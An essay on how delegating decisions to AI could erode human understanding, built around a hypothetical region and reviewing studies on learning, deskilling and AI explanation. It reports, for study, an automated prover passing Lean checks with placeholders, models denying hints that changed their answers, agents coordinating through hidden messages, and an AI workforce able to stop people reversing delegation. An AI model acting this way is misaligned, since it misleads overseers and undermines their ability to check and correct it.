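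*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the failures that groups of AI agents could produce. Reid and colleagues also warn of agents that coordinate through hidden messages and of oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. An organization that runs all the agents can insist on plain language and check that the messages mean what they appear to mean. Organizations that share a platform would have to agree on such a rule, and on the open internet nobody could impose it. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on how such systems fail has gaps, and that some oversight techniques depend on properties of today's models that may not last.

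Systems that are easy to understand individually can produce baffling results when they interact. In 2011, two booksellers' programs priced the same used biology book on Amazon. Each day, one set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, and the other at 127.059%. Both prices rose by about 27% per round, until the cheaper copy cost more than $1.7 million. A biologist worked out the cause from a few days of prices, but only because there were two programs, each with one simple rule. Thousands of learning systems reacting to one another would be far harder to explain.

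Kulveit and colleagues think law could also become hard to understand. If AI systems did most of the drafting and interpreting, they might favor rules that machines process easily, and citizens would need AI to navigate them. A legislature could prevent this by refusing to pass any bill its members could not understand, but it would give up whatever the more complicated bills would have achieved.

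People who could not follow the dealings directly might still follow them through records, if the records reliably included what mattered. At the software company, AI review tools wrote about half of all comments on pull requests. AI also wrote titles in such a uniform style that He and colleagues listed their use of titles to sort changes by type as a weakness of the study. AI summaries are attractive because nobody can read 240,000 case files a day. But an accurate summary can still leave out a fact the reader would have asked about, and the reader won't discover the omission without opening the files.

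Christiano feared a problem worse than omission, suggesting that a police system built to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might end up hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. Lindmoor's records are honest, so its only problem is that somebody else has chosen what goes into them. Institutions can limit both problems by keeping the original files, having people check a random sample of summaries against them, and gathering some figures independently, as Lindmoor's auditors do.

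### Experts who are not replaced

An institution can recover from much of this while it still employs people who know the work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that training may decline before AI takes over a job. A student who expects AI to read scans within ten years has less reason to become a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to pay for her training. As trained people become scarce, the case for using AI gets stronger. Those who remain may also lose skill as they practice less, which experiments on individuals have begun to test.

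Park says the pool of experts in American mathematics is shrinking. Universities are not replacing mathematicians who retire. This year George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics, Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a 30% reduction. The administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, and although Congress rejected most of the cut, universities froze hiring during the months of uncertainty, so AI is probably not the main cause. Park also points to a "reasonable-sounding inference" that nobody needs to pay humans for mathematics that machines can do, but gives no evidence of how many decisions it has influenced.

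Park's reasons for worrying about the loss are stronger than the evidence that AI is causing it. Mathematical judgment takes years of training that recordings cannot replace, just as nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after watching videos. AI research uses this judgment too. When researchers took apart a small neural network that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, they found that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle. They could see this only because they already knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics that describes such rotations.

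Checking by computer also depends on experts. One team asked an automated system to translate a proof into Lean, a language in which software can check each step. The system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. AI has become better at such translations, so this weakness may fade, but someone will still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question people wanted answered. Park therefore wants AI systems to put their most important claims into checkable form, and public institutions to employ independent experts who can judge those claims. Park concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or serve the wrong objective.

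Governments can keep paying experts after market demand for them is gone, as they pay for armies in peacetime, but this funding is hard to sustain. In 1984 a national committee warned that federal support for American mathematics had eroded. Funding then rose substantially but never reached the committee's targets, and the commitment faded within a decade.

### Taking decisions back

If Lindmoor wanted people to make its 240,000 daily decisions again, it would need at least the 5,000 reviewers in the table, and probably several times as many, because deciding a case takes longer than checking one. A region of two million people could find that many workers, but too few would already know the job, and waiting lists would grow while the rest learned it.

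On AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano explained why he thinks mass delegation eventually becomes irreversible. He imagined a society that had handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. The systems in Lindmoor would not resist, so only the lack of an alternative would prevent a reversal there. Keep The Future Human makes a similar point about oil companies and the internet, which nobody can simply turn off.

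A change can be reversed even when reversing it is expensive. Many banks still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that few universities teach, and replacing them is slow and risky. Commonwealth Bank of Australia has paid hundreds of millions of dollars to do it. An institution can make it less expensive to stop relying on AI by running one department without it for a week each year, or by delegating for a fixed term so that somebody has to argue for renewal. These precautions cost money every year and will look wasteful while the systems work well.

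### Where the accounts disagree

Christiano describes a decline similar to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but gives a different cause. In his account, AI is much better at pursuing what people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, than what they want, and the gap widens until human reasoning can no longer correct it. This happens because people have failed to align AI with their intentions, so the outcome would not be safe. Christiano thought it more likely that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

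*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence even if each AI system does what its users ask. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and will serve them less once AI supplies these. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Lindmoor is close to the relative kind. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be an enormous loss even if living standards didn't fall, because people could no longer direct society's resources toward their own ends. They also expect relative disempowerment to be hard to contain, since a state that pays its citizens an income no longer depends on their taxes. Someone could reject this prediction and still accept most of the seven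 steps, because whether good outcomes would last is a separate question from how understanding disappears.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. It points out that these scenarios all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption also matters for the seven steps, because a serious failure, a shortage of money or a public revolt could halt delegation while there were still enough experts to take the work back.

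In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align AI better and undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer undo the damage would lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the drift he described might be brief. Shulman's argument fits Lindmoor less well, because his example of damage people would undo was manipulation by websites that maximize clicks. Lindmoor's residents have good clinics and lower taxes, and they would reverse course only if they wanted understanding enough to give some of that up.

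## How using AI changes what people themselves understand

If Lindmoor ever wanted people to make its decisions again, its planners and doctors would need to know how. Years of working with AI might erode that knowledge, or might add to it, since a system that can draft a budget could perhaps also teach budgeting to the officials who sign it. Researchers have found both effects, but the findings conflict much less once we separate what people can do with AI's help from what they can do later without it.

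### Practice scores and test scores

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey AI help with mathematics. Knowledge at Wharton describes three groups among the nearly 1,000 students. One practiced with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a version that had teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and the third without AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares the results with those of the group that had no AI.

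| Help during practice | Practice problems solved correctly | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Students who practiced without AI had the lowest practice scores, but neither of the groups that used AI beat them on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have misjudged how much each group learned. Compared with students who practiced alone, those who used the plain chatbot learned less, and those whose chatbot gave hints learned no more.

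Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do while they have help, from learning, the lasting change that shows up later without it. Zhu and colleagues use this distinction to argue that a correct answer is not enough to show understanding. AI easily raises performance because it supplies part of the answer. Whether people also learn depends on what they do while using it.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a milder case among 153 students in a course on mathematical proof. Researchers randomly chose which students got AI help first. Those students scored 2.56 points higher than the others on homework while the others waited for access, but 2.47 points lower on a midterm taken without AI. The midterm difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. But an exam gain as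 large as the homework gain is unlikely.

### Programmers and a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write both programs by itself. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

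The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. People also need to be able to find errors to check code that an AI has written.

Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
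|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check their code, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

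The seven who asked the AI only about concepts did nearly as well on the quiz as the programmers without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the more capable or curious programmers may have chosen the better approaches. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

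Getting people to practice without AI was difficult. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did.

### Experienced doctors

Experts who use AI might lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. In the three months before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate in 648 unaided examinations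 was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, earlier trials that compared the same doctors with and without AI made the AI look more helpful than it is.

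The study was not randomized, however. That winter Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have missed more. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as regression to the mean would predict. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, treats that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such tools.

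Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably still knew what an adenoma is. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a loss of vigilance, which matters a great deal to patients, but not a loss of understanding.

### When AI teaches

AI tutors have produced some large gains. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics undergraduates at Harvard one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around active learning. Half the students took the lessons in the reverse order. After the AI lesson, students scored a median of 4.5 out of 5 on a test, about a point more than after the class, according to Machine Herald (2026). Unlike the Turkish chatbot in Bastani's study, which replaced some of the students' own work, the Harvard tutor replaced a teacher.

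*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measures how much results changed from earlier years in classes whose instructors designed their own AI tools, and compares that with the change in control classes. Most of the tests were supervised exams on paper. Learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. *StudentBench* (2026) finds equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

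*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, enough to move a median student to about the 58th percentile. In its own experiment, AI access also raised test scores, but the advantage faded with time. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which is another reason to be cautious about the results.

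*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Maryland that randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without an AI assistant built into the course website. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for that drop was weaker.

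However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so only once. If that 15% accounted for the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations, their grades would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, from the middle of the class to almost the bottom. Bartanen rejects this as implausible. Access might have affected students in other ways, perhaps by encouraging them to use other chatbots, or the two groups of 15 instructors might have differed by chance.

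The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students toward an answer, and fewer than 1% of requests asked for feedback on a student's own work. The university is still holding off on a wider release, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Liu's other recent study, of 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but they may have done better because they were keener on mathematics.

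### What the learner still has to do

One explanation for the mixed results is that AI tutors help students learn only if they hold back answers. The Turkish experiment fits this explanation, but *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) does not. In that study, 334 university students prepared for an exam with money at stake. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a blog summary, reports that students with unrestricted access outscored those who had to read first by 0.21 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access tended to consult the tutor when they got stuck and built their understanding gradually.

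The results make more sense together if people learn what they still have to work out for themselves. The students with the tutor wanted to pass an exam they would sit alone, so they had a reason to think through the tutor's answers. The Turkish students could finish their practice problems without thinking much, and many did. Software can encourage either habit, but it doesn't fully determine which one people adopt, since the programmers used the same assistant in six different ways.

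The extra thinking usually takes time. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more than 6,000 middle-school students a week after they practiced mathematics online. During practice, students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. The most encouraging results came from combining AI with a rule that students had to master one exercise before starting the next, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

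People mostly use AI at work to get something done, and what they learn is a side effect. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) tried to make learning a goal as well. Participants chose exercises for people with different needs, and for each case software selected the kind of help they received, such as a recommended answer with reasons, the reasons alone, or help only on request. Using data from 142 earlier participants, the researchers trained one version of the software to produce correct decisions and another to improve how well people later answered questions without AI.

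Buçinca and colleagues tested decision-support software in experiments with 316 and 964 people. The version trained for accuracy reliably led to better decisions than the other kinds of support. People learned more with the version trained for learning than with the other version only in the first experiment, and only if they did not especially enjoy thinking. The researchers suspect that the software had too few good options to choose from. They knew of only one technique with evidence that it helps people learn during such work, giving reasons without a recommendation, and the evidence came from one study.

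Accuracy is also easier to aim for than learning, because software can score every decision but learning is measured only by an occasional test. Employers have the same difficulty measuring learning. Lindmoor's auditors count deaths and outages continuously, but nobody tests whether the planners could still plan a bus route. Buçinca and colleagues add that workers usually pick up skills when they ask each other for help, but do not seem to when an AI gives them a recommendation with an explanation.

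### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers a longer record than any of these experiments. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals soon began studying with programs stronger than any human. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

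Whole professions can therefore get better at something after machines surpass them. But Go players had strong reasons to learn, because they still had to play without help, which Lindmoor's officials never do. Good moves also don't prove understanding, since a player who memorized the openings a program plays most often would score well on a similar program's ratings, whether or not he could explain them. Experiments in which chess grandmasters learn from a program test understanding more directly.

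*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a similar split between elite and ordinary users in programming. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs in their records that AI was doing the practice for them. Users with stronger signs tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the leading international contests, where competitors cannot use AI. The study is observational, so the slower improvement may have occurred because people who were already losing interest turned to AI.

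### Illusions of understanding in science

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that scientists who understand less because they use AI may not notice, and so may do nothing about it. They describe three illusions. In the first, scientists who use AI to predict or model something believe they understand it more deeply than they do, just as people overestimate how well they understand zippers. In the second, scientists may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. In the third, they believe AI has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although its data and its makers give it a particular one.

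Messeri and Crockett worry most about a whole field sharing these illusions. If the methods that suit AI replace the others, scientists could publish more while understanding less, and there would be fewer people working in other ways who might point this out.

Experiments, mostly with students and programmers, have given mixed results on whether AI causes the first illusion, in which people overestimate what they know. The plain chatbot made Bastani's students learn less, but they did not think it had. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which AI recommendations left workers overconfident about doing similar tasks later. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers rated their own learning lower if they had used AI, and they were right. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised students' scores without raising their opinion of their own knowledge. The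 other two illusions occur across whole fields, so tests on individuals cannot detect them.

### From one skill to a generation

Most of the experiments lasted between an hour and a semester. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why long-term evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. Those records mostly capture people using skills they already have, so they could show no sign of a problem for years while fewer newcomers acquired the skills.

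Nearly everyone in these studies had also learned a good deal before AI could do their work. The Polish doctors had practiced for decades, and the programmers already knew Python, the language Trio is written in. A child who grows up in Lindmoor would start without that kind of experience, though she might have a better tutor than they had. Bastani's chatbot and the assistants in the Maryland and Trio studies ran on versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models may teach better, and they can do much more of the work.

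Losing a single skill may not matter. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and this has done little harm. An institution can also maintain a skill it rarely uses, as airlines do by having pilots practice flying manually. Lindmoor could do the same for its doctors and engineers, and the tutoring experiments suggest that AI would help.

Lindmoor's budget is a harder case. Each of these experiments needed a test written by someone who knew the right answers, and many people already understand the physics, proofs and algebra that the students were learning. No human yet knows why the bus route closed, so no one in Lindmoor could write a test on it, and officials there would need AI to teach them the reason.

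## Whether AI can explain its results to humans

A place like Lindmoor need not exist if AI can teach officials the reasons for its budgets. Researchers have tested this possibility most closely in chess, where programs have long played better than any human and can score every move a learner makes. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks players can still disagree with these programs but have "lost the ability to explain why".

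### Explanation as a conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation, as a tutor would, which they call agentic interpretability. The model works out what the learner knows and has misunderstood, then decides what to explain next without waiting for the right question. The learner gradually learns how the model behaves. For example, Lindmoor's finance minister might assume that the budget counts passengers, when it counts journeys that people could not make in any other way. A written explanation could easily leave her mistake uncorrected, but a good tutor would find it within a few questions.

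This approach can leave out something important, because a conversation covers only what the learner asks and what the model brings up. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the internals instead for models that might deceive people where the stakes are high. They also concede that even a cooperative model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does, just as native speakers follow grammar rules they cannot state.

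Kim and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and their method is hard to test because the learner's replies are part of it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that results are difficult to reproduce when each person has a different conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest asking learners to predict what the model would do in a new case. The minister would pass if she could say which routes would close under next year's budget. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used a related test, in which 118 people discussed a problem with a language model and then had to carry out the solution alone.

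### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that much of what its network represents corresponds to human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network that humans did not already have and tried to teach them to people.

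They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers, *v*. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a weaker line that it had considered. The network's activity after *t* moves is *z⁺ₜ* in the preferred line and *z⁻ₜ* in the weaker one. They required *v·z⁺ₜ* to be higher than *v·z⁻ₜ* at every step, so that the concept was more strongly present throughout the preferred line. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Of the lists that met the condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of the numbers in *v* to zero and removes irrelevant detail.

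Many of the directions were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept mattered, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct *v* more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

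Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

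Together, the four grandmasters' score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. But there were only four of them, and each had only about a dozen puzzles, so a couple of easy ones could account for one player's gain. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

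In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first sent it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later White gives up the queen for less valuable pieces, which leaves White better off if the pawn has advanced but losing if it hasn't. A player who sees this can explain why AlphaZero took the detour and what would happen without it. However, the researchers could not say exactly what this plan had in common with the others that came from the same *v*, so the grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet name.

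*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a concept from examples. But they could apply it to new cases after reading a definition that a program had learned.

### Putting machine concepts into words

Some machine concepts may have no name in any human language. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model new words for qualities such as flattery or brevity. They adjusted only the numbers that represented each new word, until using the word in a request produced answers with that quality. Then they asked the model what the word meant, which nobody had told it, and tested its description by using it in place of the word. Across seven qualities, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap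 between the model's usual answers and the target, and the model's own descriptions closed 83%.

The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking it for a "lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in a second Google model the median fell from 37 to 4. Both models apparently associated the word with brevity, which English speakers do not. The researchers already understood most of the qualities they had chosen, so we don't yet know whether new words can convey an idea that people don't already have.

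Chess networks may also rely less on human concepts in the layers that matter most to their play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive its superior play.

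By 2026, researchers were using language models to explain chess plans in plain English. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents Queen, a model that chooses moves and gives reasons for them. Cui and colleagues tested whether written explanations improve people's play. They gave 30 students puzzles from a chess manual with either no help, the manual's solution, or a description a language model wrote from a chess program's analysis. Each score below is the estimated chance of winning from the final position, and perfect play would have scored 0.722.

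| Help | Opponent makes the expected replies | Opponent makes the most troublesome of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Solution from the manual | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Description by AI | 0.604 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of help worked, but the AI's descriptions worked slightly better when the game went as expected, and the manual's when it did not.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) found that an explanation can sound right without identifying what matters. They showed language models positions that followed a strong move and positions that followed a weaker one, and asked what distinguished the two groups. Then they tested the answers on new positions, including some where the player had made the strong move but later thrown away the advantage. Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, scored 3.1%. It often cited incidental details,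 such as which squares the queens stood on. Press and Golubev then had the model propose general ideas, checked each against 200,000 positions, and kept those that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones. When the model could use these ideas, it scored 29.6%. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations 59.9% of the time, though this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%).

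Fable 5 was explaining another program's moves, and a system might explain its own moves better. Still, a very capable model can explain badly until somebody builds a way to test its explanations. Such a test is easy in chess because a program can judge any position, but it would be harder to score 200,000 alternative budgets for Lindmoor.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, though it looks like one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it correctly describes what caused the output. This requires that the stated steps influenced the answer, that the answer depends on them, and that the account is complete and sound.

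Researchers can test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by slipping a hint into a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1–20% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations* (2026) reports that some models even deny seeing a hint that demonstrably changed their answer. A 2026 comparison of 12 openly available models, also cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The way a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did, so developers may be able to improve faithfulness through training.

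How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what people want from it. The pawn in AlphaZero's puzzle makes the queen sacrifice work whether or not that is how AlphaZero chose the move, and anyone can confirm this by playing out both positions. Press and Golubev look for reasons of this kind, which are true of the position but need not match the program's computation. Likewise, a transport planner in Lindmoor could learn a good reason for closing the bus route from a system that had closed it for a different reason. But passengers who want to challenge the decision need the actual reason. If the system closed the route because of a mistaken population forecast but gave fuel costs as the reason, their appeal would dispute the fuel costs and leave the forecast unchallenged.

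### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also convince people without leaving them better informed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about political issues. AI shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. These limits also cut the checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

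The total number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked to a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. If Lindmoor surveyed its residents on how well the systems explained themselves, it would be measuring whether residents felt they had learned a lot.

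These systems had the goal of persuading people, which an honest tutor would not have, but persuasion need not involve falsehood. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims scored above the accuracy threshold, and people were less persuaded when they knew its purpose was to persuade them. But even accurate claims can persuade people without helping them understand a decision. For example, a passenger could be won over by thirty-seven true statements in favor of closing a bus route and still not know what would have kept it open.

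Experiments on AI advice have found a similar problem. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In a 2023 study of people solving mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce this over-reliance if an explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. A passenger could use an explanation to check a claim about fuel costs, but not a claim that thousands of considerations together favored a swimming pool.

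### Rules too long to hold in mind

Some AI results may have no short explanation. Suppose an office decides whether to keep a bus route based on 20 yes-or-no facts about it. If only three matter, the rule might be that a route stays open when it is full in the morning, costs little per passenger and has no other route nearby. An official can learn this rule in a minute, apply it to any route and tell passengers on a closed route what would have saved it.

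Now suppose that the answer depends on all 20 facts and follows no pattern. The office's only rule is then a table with a separate answer for each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. An official who read one row every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 364 working days to finish and would remember almost none of it.

A cleverer teacher could not shorten the table. It is a string of *n* = 1,048,576 yes-or-no answers, so there are 2ⁿ possible tables. In any code made of yeses and noes, fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions are at least ten symbols shorter than the table. Fewer than one table in 500 can therefore have such a description, and for the rest, the shortest explanation is nearly as long as the table itself.

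Real decisions are seldom so disorderly. A system that performs well on cases it has never seen must have found some regularities, and people may be able to learn those. A short rule might agree with 95% of the table's rows, but it would be wrong in the remaining 52,000 or so, which might well include the decisions that puzzle people most. Cui and colleagues found the same trade-off between brevity and accuracy in chess. A full list of replies and counter-replies grew exponentially as they included more variations, while the English description grew much more slowly. They call putting strategy into words "beneficial but lossy".

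Passengers can learn something useful without understanding the whole table. They could look up the 20 rows that differ from their own route's row by a single fact and see whether any one change would have kept the route open. Lindmoor's officials could do the same by rerunning the budget with one input changed. But if the budget has 5,000 inputs, testing changes to two at a time would mean trying about 12.5 million pairs, and officials might learn nothing about the next route from the results for one.

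### Limits of minds and limits of time

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He thinks human minds are universal, much as even a simple computer can run any program given enough time and memory. When a problem needs more speed or memory than a brain has, people can use machines to add both. On this view, an AI might think faster than people do, but it could not have a kind of idea that people are unable to understand.

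The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that every kind of mind has fixed limits. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, he called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. Rats are closed to some things that monkeys can grasp, as monkeys are to some things that people can. McGinn saw no reason why humans should be an exception. He believed that the brain produces consciousness in a natural way that people will probably never understand.

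The comparison with monkeys may be misleading, because people can ask questions they are unable to answer and monkeys cannot. With writing and mathematics, people have also learned to reason about things nobody can picture, such as ten-dimensional spaces. Deutsch's argument has a gap too, because an official who carried out every step of Lindmoor's budget with pencil and paper might still not see why the route closed. Deutsch's claim also covers only things that have an explanation, and the patternless table has none. The grandmasters' results cannot settle the dispute, because Schut and colleagues discarded the hard-to-teach concepts before any human saw them.

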